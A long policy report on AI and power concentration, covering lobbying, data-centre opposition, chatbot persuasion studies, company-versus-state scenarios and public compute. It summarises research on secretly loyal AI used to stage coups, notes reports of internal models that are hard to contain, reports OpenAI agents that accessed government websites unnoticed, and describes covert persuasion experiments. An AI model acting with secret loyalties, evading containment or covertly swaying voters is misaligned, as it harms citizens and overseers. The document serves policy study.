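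Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the 2024 bill, so the companies weren't solely responsible for the veto. Anthropic supported the 2025 law. Still, although both states passed laws that much of the industry disliked, they moved in the direction most of it wanted. Money and lobbying seem to have affected what the laws required more than whether they passed.

Data centres have met the most effective resistance. In the midterms, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Opponents tend to arrange such votes where they expect to win, so these results overstate national opposition. Still, a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the issue helped decide several important races.

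Local opponents had been stopping projects well before the election. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of data centre projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In autumn 2025, Google withdrew a plan for Indianapolis and Microsoft withdrew one for Caledonia, Wisconsin.

Companies can often build somewhere else, though. When Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex a proposed data center site in August 2025, the developer kept the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that uses far less water. The city's residents got a better project, but they didn't stop it. Local votes affect where and how companies build much more than they affect the total amount of compute or who controls it.

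Employees can object to work that neighbours never see. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when its engineers had less job security and the company was more interested in military work.

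Staff objected again in 2026. POGO lists warnings from company insiders, some of which came in the same month as the White House accord, among the pressures on the industry that autumn. Axios reported that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. These employees have more leverage than most citizens, but they are a small, highly paid and unelected group, and many own shares that would lose value if their employer slowed down.

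### The railroad comparison

In *AI's railroad to corruption* (2026), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman fears a return to the politics of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century in the United States, when a few railroad and industrial magnates became enormously rich and bribed politicians to protect their monopolies. He begins by comparing investment in railroads with investment in data centres. The United States spent 2.24% of its GDP a year on railroads between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data centres will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year.

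The railroad figure measures actual spending, while most of the data-centre figure is a forecast. Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If the United States accounts for about 72% of that, in line with its share of compute, it is spending roughly 2.3% of its GDP, about the same share as it once spent on railroads. Spending is already very high, but investors could still lose confidence long before 2032.

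Zuckerman argues that both technologies need so much capital that only the richest companies can build them, and that concentrated wealth then corrupts politics. The railroads certainly did corrupt politics. In 1867 and 1868 Congressman Oakes Ames sold colleagues cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, a construction company that was making large profits from building the Union Pacific railroad with government support. When newspapers exposed the sales in 1872, some of the most senior politicians in the country turned out to have been involved.

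Railroads had more to gain from bribery than AI companies do. The federal government gave them about 130 million acres of land, and a line's owners could make one town rich and ruin another by choosing its route. A farmer with only one line nearby had no other way to get wheat to market, whereas most AI customers can choose between several developers. AI companies want permits, electricity, export licences and government contracts. These are valuable, but they mostly don't depend on one vote in Congress.

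Buying a politician was also simpler then, because state legislatures chose United States senators until 1913. A railroad needed to win over only a few dozen legislators to get an ally into the Senate, while Leading the Future tried to persuade the voters of South Carolina and failed.

Railroad regulation is a closer match. In the 1870s angry farmers got several Midwestern states to limit what railroads could charge. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, but in 1886 it stopped states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders. Congress responded the next year by creating a national regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish it. Olney explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, even though that supervision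 was "almost entirely nominal".

An AI company could see the White House accord the same way, especially if national rules later replaced the states' laws. But Olney was right only for a while. In 1906, Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates.

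## Does more compute bring more power to persuade or organise?

A company that cannot win over politicians may try to persuade voters instead, and it could use a chatbot to argue with millions of them at once. If the largest models were also the most persuasive, the few developers that can train them would have a political tool that nobody else could match.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest test of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points, compared with a control group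 that had no such conversation.

The models' training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000, so the researchers could estimate how much size adds. They compared this with the effects of post-training (the later training that gives a model its habits and style) and prompting (the written instructions it receives).

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
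| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training but about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Increasing a training run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion at the $2.35 per GPU-hour used earlier, and would add 1.6 points of persuasion if the trend continued. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added more and cost almost nothing.

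The researchers also made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. At each turn it wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly fifty times as much compute to train. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

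However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants, so the small model still depended on a large company's product. Open-weight models have since become good enough that one could probably do the choosing, but a political group would still need the data to train it.

The results also leave open whether compute matters in post-training. Only OpenAI knows how many chips it used to improve GPT-4o, and a developer with more chips can try more ways of training a model. A shortage of compute does little to stop a developer from building a persuasive model, but it may make the most persuasive one harder to build. Hackenburg and colleagues think that actors with privileged access to the best post-training could gain a substantial advantage.

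Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive.

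In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had frontier models compete with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 90 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

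Small models can also write quickly and cheaply. The AI wrote around 1,900 words in a typical conversation. Even if it wrote twelve versions of every reply, an open-weight model on busy chips could produce its side of such a conversation for about a cent, at the rates Ornn gives. A hundred million of these conversations would cost about $1 million, roughly a quarter of what Leading the Future spent on the South Carolina Senate race, though it would be harder to find that many people willing to talk.

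### Getting voters to listen

Chatbots can also change which candidate people prefer. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, where participants talked with a model that supported one of the top two candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts.

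But the participants had agreed to take part and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign has to reach people who are busy with other things. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) explain that to be persuaded, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Paid experiments measure only the second step.

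Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But while a campaign can easily buy more adverts, nobody has found a reliable way to get millions of voters to start talking to its chatbot. The chatbots in those experiments were only about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models outperformed adverts, so the cost advantage may have grown.

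A campaign could send voters short AI-written messages, which take less of their time than a conversation. In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about 70% as much as a conversation with it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. But any competent campaign worker can write a 200-word message, so this gives the owners of AI little that their opponents lack.

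The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would have to talk to people repeatedly or shortly before they vote.

### The assistants people already use

Compute matters more for getting people's attention, which companies with popular chatbots already have. A small model may argue as well as a large one, but few people will choose it to help with their taxes or homework if a better assistant is free. Serving hundreds of millions of users also takes a huge number of chips. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, the companies supplying it could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

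Chatbots are still a minor source of political information. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports an earlier survey in which 15% of respondents expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68% expected to use news articles. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) describes voters who wanted a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Such requests seem rare. Anthropic reports that about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude included one in late September.

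The best evidence on what a company could do with a popular assistant comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app and paid 3,160 registered voters in three states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

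Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 percentage point (too small to distinguish from zero) and 21 points. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Users whose conversations offered more openings to raise the topic saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

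The tenfold difference partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when persuasion is strongest, but some users had seen the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this comparison was not randomised. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

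A real company could also go further than Velez and colleagues did, by training the model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, and by continuing for years. But it would usually face voters with firmer opinions than most Americans have about a basic income. It could also lose customers, since users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

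Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election, and the owner of a popular assistant would not have to buy advertising to cause one. Velez and colleagues' result makes secret control of the electorate look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small influence that occasionally matters.

### Mistakes and deliberate slant

Chatbots can harm voters without anyone intending it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

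Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. Someone who gets the wrong deadline may lose their vote whatever caused the mistake, but such mistakes don't give the company political power unless they hurt one side more than the other.

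Models can make more errors when arguing for one side without anyone planning it. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. The models had probably learned the difference from their training data. An audit that found this pattern would reveal a real bias, but it would not be evidence that a company wanted one side to win.

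Deliberate slant in a chatbot's answers is easiest to notice when it is clumsy. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatment. Users noticed quickly, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A chatbot that only left out the best argument for one side would be harder to catch, because each answer could look reasonable on its own.

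Outsiders can still look for hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and changing only the party or candidate. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, since the persuasion has to show up in what the chatbot tells people. But auditors can't see private conversations, and a company could slant its answers only for certain users. Publicizing bias would also help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

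### Help with agreeing and organising

AI can also help people work out what they want together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Each person privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those with the broadest predicted support. After members criticised the winning statement, the system revised it.

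Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, and a professional might have done better. People also agree much more easily in a short experiment than on a law that will cost some of them money.

Researchers have also used AI to make political arguments less hostile. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe an experiment in which AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, which improved the conversation and made opponents more respectful of each other's right to disagree.

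Few governments have put such tools to serious use. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) lists 13 possible uses of AI in politics, including explaining bills, comparing candidates' programmes with what they later do, and helping residents propose projects for a city budget. Reber calls the potential of language models in citizen participation "largely unrealized", partly because researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. People who read only the summary won't know if it leaves out a minority's main objection.

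AI could also make it cheaper to organise. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot made British adults more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Unions and tenants' associations often need to get such people to act, because many of their supporters never do anything.

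People give up almost nothing to sign a petition, though, whereas strikers lose wages and may be sacked. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can persuade people to take such risks. Better organisation also wouldn't restore the leverage of workers whose employer no longer needs them. It would help most where people still have votes or work to withhold but struggle to coordinate.

Individuals can use an AI assistant to draft a claim for unpaid wages or find the clause in a long bill that affects them, but they have to check the results. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46% of Americans expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 20% thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

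### Who can take the help away

A citizens' group that relies on a company's assistant also depends on the company's rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, and tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Read literally, the lobbying ban could cover a tenants' association that uses ChatGPT to write to legislators about rent control. Anthropic also had a broad ban on campaigning and lobbying, but relaxed it in September 2025. Both companies had reasons to worry about election interference, but they can change how millions of people may use their assistants for politics without consulting those people.

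Open-weight models, which no developer can revoke, reduce this dependence for most of the uses above. A group can use one to summarise bills, translate leaflets, draft letters or run a discussion like those in the Habermas experiment. The group would depend more on a developer in a difficult lawsuit, where the other side may have the best model and the group could lose the case by using a slightly worse one.

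Running its own model doesn't give a group a way to reach people, either. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business rules to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in Italy. A union could write its messages with a model on its own computer and still need a company like Meta to deliver them.

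## Could a company with the most compute overpower a government?

No AI company today is close to as powerful as a large state. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1% of the world's income. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion, while the US federal government spends around $7 trillion a year and also has courts, police and an army. To overpower a government, a company would need some advantage other than money, and several researchers think a big enough lead in AI might provide one.

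### From months ahead to years ahead

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sets out the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect them from hackers, fraudsters and drones that use AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Everyone's safety would then depend partly on whoever supplies the best AI. Her argument has five more steps, and only the early ones are based on observation.

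| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading developers are only months apart | Observed for released models |
| AI speeds up AI research | Partly observed |
| A lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in ability | Conjecture |
| The state can defend itself against the leader's AI only by using that AI | Conjecture |
| The company gains power over the state | Conjecture |

Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in AI capability for about two years. Outsiders can't confirm that this is also true of the companies' unreleased models, which Axios reported in November were far more powerful than the public ones.

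Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has grown since June. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this passage but argues that people should ignore what the companies say about AI risk, since they call for restraint and then release stronger models. Outside the companies, METR, which tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*).

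Faster research matters because a rival that is four months behind lacks whatever the leader achieved in those four months. In a simple version:

> Gap in ability = lead in months × speed of progress

If AI progress became twice as fast, a four-month lead would equal eight months of progress at the old pace. If it became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal 40 months. The leading model 40 months before December 2026 was GPT-4, so the rival would be in roughly the position of somebody using GPT-4 against the best models of late 2026.

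The tenfold figure is invented, and nobody has observed a speedup close to that size. Doubling the speed gives a gap only slightly larger than the six to seven months that already separate open-weight from closed models in hacking. Research might not speed up much further, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Rivals may also catch up by stealing the leader's methods or distilling its models. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI improves once it does most of the research, though she thinks there is "a good chance" of a huge gap.

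Software security offers a small precedent for this dependence on a single supplier. Makers of operating systems and browsers used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. But governments could still buy strong models from OpenAI or Google. In Cotra's extreme case, no other model would be good enough, and people would have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude.

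Cotra describes two ways the company could then gain power over the state. It could sell the government AI that was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would be like filling the government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. The second route is more speculative, since building factories, obtaining materials and testing weapons all take time and are hard to hide.

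To overpower a government, the company would need to control its own AI. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their strongest internal models were hard to contain, and a chief executive can't rely on AI that might not obey. Progress in making AI follow its operators' intentions would make it safer in most respects, but also more useful to somebody trying to seize power.

### Power without cooperation

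Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, which limits what one person can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone at an AI developer could make AI secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. No existing AI is that good in all these areas.

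Compute determines how many AI workers a small group could command. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 is 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents, and the same share would let OpenAI run between 4 and 19 million at once. For comparison, the US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines companies with up to hundreds of millions of AI workers. A single company could not run that many on these figures unless the agents became much more efficient.

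Millions of AI agents could do the planning, analysis and administration that companies and governments now have to hire people to do, though they would not amount to an army. Hadshar points out that even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into work quickly, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are difficult to organise in large numbers. The owner of an AI model can instead run more copies, as long as there are chips to run them on.

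The loyalty of a force matters as much as its size. Suppose a plot against a government succeeds only if 20 commanders obey an illegal order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model held those posts, they would probably all make the same decision, so the chance would be close to 90%.

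Real commanders do not decide independently. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Human officers may therefore also go along with a coup together. But the plotters first have to convince them, and anyone they approach might expose the plot. The essay adds that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of institutions that can block a decision, and that these protections all depend on a plotter needing many people.

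If the model instead reliably refused illegal orders, all 20 copies would refuse, and the plot would be less likely to succeed than with human commanders. Whoever trains the model would in effect choose how every copy responds. This makes a secret loyalty dangerous, especially if an AI workforce could pass it on to later models without any employee knowing. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are most likely to try this.

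A company's secretly loyal AI would have little power, though, unless a government first put it in charge of something important. Governments can therefore take the fairly simple precaution of buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This works only while more than one supplier is good enough, so it would fail if Cotra were right about the size of the leader's advantage.

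Most of the coup report is about seizing power within a single country. In a forum post announcing it, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in AI. A company taking this route would need the state's power as well as its own.

### What governments can do to a company

Governments already have a lot of power over AI companies. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a government can tax their owners, arrest their managers or cut off their electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government could also order the cloud companies to stop serving them. A company could copy a model's parameters to another site in advance, but it would still need very many chips to run millions of agents.

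Companies have overpowered governments before. The British East India Company conquered much of India, and in 1803 its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's. But the British government remained more powerful than the company. Parliament began regulating it in 1773 and later ended its trading monopolies. In 1858, after many of the company's Indian soldiers had rebelled, the Crown took over its territories and army.

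The company needed a charter from Parliament and soldiers willing to fight for it. An AI company needs permits, electricity and imported chips, but it might not need soldiers. An AI company would also be a greater danger to a weak foreign government than to its own, because a country whose banks and ministries ran on an American model could not seize a data centre in Texas.

The US government could realistically threaten to seize an AI company, but its power to do so is limited. It took over most of the railroads in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president might therefore need a new law to seize an AI company, and a fast-moving developer could extend its lead before Congress passed one.

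People disagree about whether the government should take control of AI. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that such a dangerous technology cannot be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and describes demands for central control as a familiar reaction to new technology. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

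Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers that a government lead the first project to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. It argues that a company's AI would by default answer to the chief executive or the board, and that company boards were not designed to control political power. But the same AI in government hands might answer to the president, so nationalisation could prevent a power grab by a company's leaders while making one by the president easier.

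Governments also have to notice a threat before they can stop it, and they can see a data centre without knowing what the models inside are doing. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year. OpenAI itself had not noticed the intrusion. Accessing a government website is very different from controlling an agency, but the incident suggests that inspecting data centres is not enough to detect a threat. Görgen adds that the White House accord gives no public authority the job of receiving reports from the companies.

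A government may also wait too long to confront an AI developer. Switching off the developer's data centres does the country little harm if people mostly use its AI to draft emails, but much more if hospitals, banks and the army can't work without it. This threat weakens as the country grows more dependent on the AI, so the government has the most power over the company before there is an obvious reason to use it.

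Hadshar thinks a company could gain power over a government without breaking the law or defeating anybody, by offering officials things they want, turning the public against its opponents and benefiting from changes too fast for most people to follow. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from the big technology companies, and voters accept this because state payments are making them richer. A few people then decide foreign policy and investment. The government's power to seize a data centre would not help in this case, because the officials who could use it would not want to.

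Rival developers offer some protection from both force and quiet influence. If another developer is only a few months behind and the gap in ability stays modest, the government can use that developer's models to check the leader's, or switch to them. Rivals also have good reason to object to a company that is becoming too powerful. Cotra accepts that keeping several companies evenly matched would help, but doubts anyone could arrange this precisely. She also warns that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

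### One author's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter by an author using the name nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

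Routes that depend on the head of an AI company alone account for about 8% of the total, while heads of government play a part in more than half. The two most likely routes are a dictatorship pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. nonplus thinks a company acting alone is less likely to succeed because its own government can see it becoming too powerful and can stop it.

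These are one person's judgements. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model can make the answers consistent with one another without making them more accurate. The essay appeared on 26 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to dispute it.

The 23% is also conditional on both assumptions holding. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of that should put the risk from these routes at about 11.5%, including about 4% from company heads acting alone. If the assumptions fail, small groups might still take control in some other way. The estimate covers only lasting control of the whole future by a tiny group. It excludes a company that dominated one country for ten years or shared power with a few hundred officials, so the chance that some company overpowers some government could be higher than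 8%.

The order of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages. A head of government already commands an army and a police force, and officials are used to obeying. A chief executive would have to acquire all of that without alarming the people who have it. Companies still matter in nonplus's account because one of the two largest routes needs a company's cooperation, which could combine the company's AI with a president's army.

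### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

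The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Power centralization" ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, behind competition between developers, dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which each scored 3.49. The difference of 0.02 is too small to show that experts consider any of these four risks worse than another.

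The experts who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

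These answers are good evidence that people who work on AI risk take the concentration of power seriously, but weak evidence about whether a company could overpower a government. The category covered both power and "unfair distribution of benefits", so experts worried about inequality and experts worried about a coup were rating the same risk. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The 18% is therefore not comparable with nonplus's 23%.

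The probabilities may also be too high. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risks than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They also found that experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with past cases to learn from, such as cybercrime. However, the last round closed in November 2025, so the experts could not take into account the faster AI research that Amodei and METR described a year later.

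## What could spread compute or its gains more widely?

The experts who rated power centralisation thought practical precautions would make catastrophic harm less likely. Governments, economists and AI researchers have proposed many, but most would block only one of the steps that lead from expensive chips to political power.

### Public compute

A government can offset the high cost of compute by buying it and sharing it out. The main American attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of AI chips. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched it as a pilot in January 2024. According to Bates in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the pilot also involves 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 contributors from outside government.

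*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, puts the pilot's initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Many projects had to share the time set aside for AI, which came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute for a training run that would cost $220 million. Almost nine-tenths of the capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which has since closed.

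Later additions have been modest too. NSF announced a gift of one million H100 GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, equal to 114 chips running for a year. NSF has also launched a $100 million program that will initially support ten hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). At $2.35 per GPU-hour, that money would rent about 490 H100s for each hub for a year. OpenAI expected to spend $100 million on compute every 18 hours in 2026. NSF seems to want NAIRR to last, since in September it created an operations centre run by two public universities (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

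Europe has more public compute. *AI Factories Update* (2026), from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers, lists 30,324 chips in operation in January 2026 and 27,104 on the way. The EU has also chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, training and advice for researchers and start-ups. The largest should have about 25,000 advanced chips each.

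The planned "gigafactories" would be much bigger. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that about €10 billion should come from governments and €20 billion from private investors, but that only about €1 billion had been committed.

The table compares these programmes with OpenAI, which used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Horizon, a new supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, has 4,000 Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA. Each chip does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100.

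| Public compute | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its start | About 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Horizon | About 9,000 | 0.5% |
| EuroHPC machines, including those on the way in January 2026 | At most 57,000 | 3% |
| Seven gigafactories, if built | At least 700,000 | 40% |

The EuroHPC figure counts every chip as a full H100, but most of the chips already running are older and do at most a third as much work. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *EuroHPC supercomputers* shows Germany's JUPITER fifth in the November 2026 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but companies rarely enter their AI data centres in that ranking.

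The gigafactories would probably use newer chips than the H100, so 700,000 is a conservative figure. Electricity use gives a fairer comparison. According to slides from EU Space (2026), one gigafactory would draw between 100 and 250 megawatts. Seven would together draw at most 1.75 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

Europe may also lack customers for such large sites. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) counts 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2025. US developers trained 28 of them, and the French company Mistral trained two. American data centres of this size usually have a frontier developer as their main customer, and Mistral is the only European candidate for that role. Sieker therefore recommends serving many smaller firms and universities, and providing technical support as well as chips. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska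 and Renda, 2025) also questions whether the sites suit the kind of AI Europeans are likely to use.

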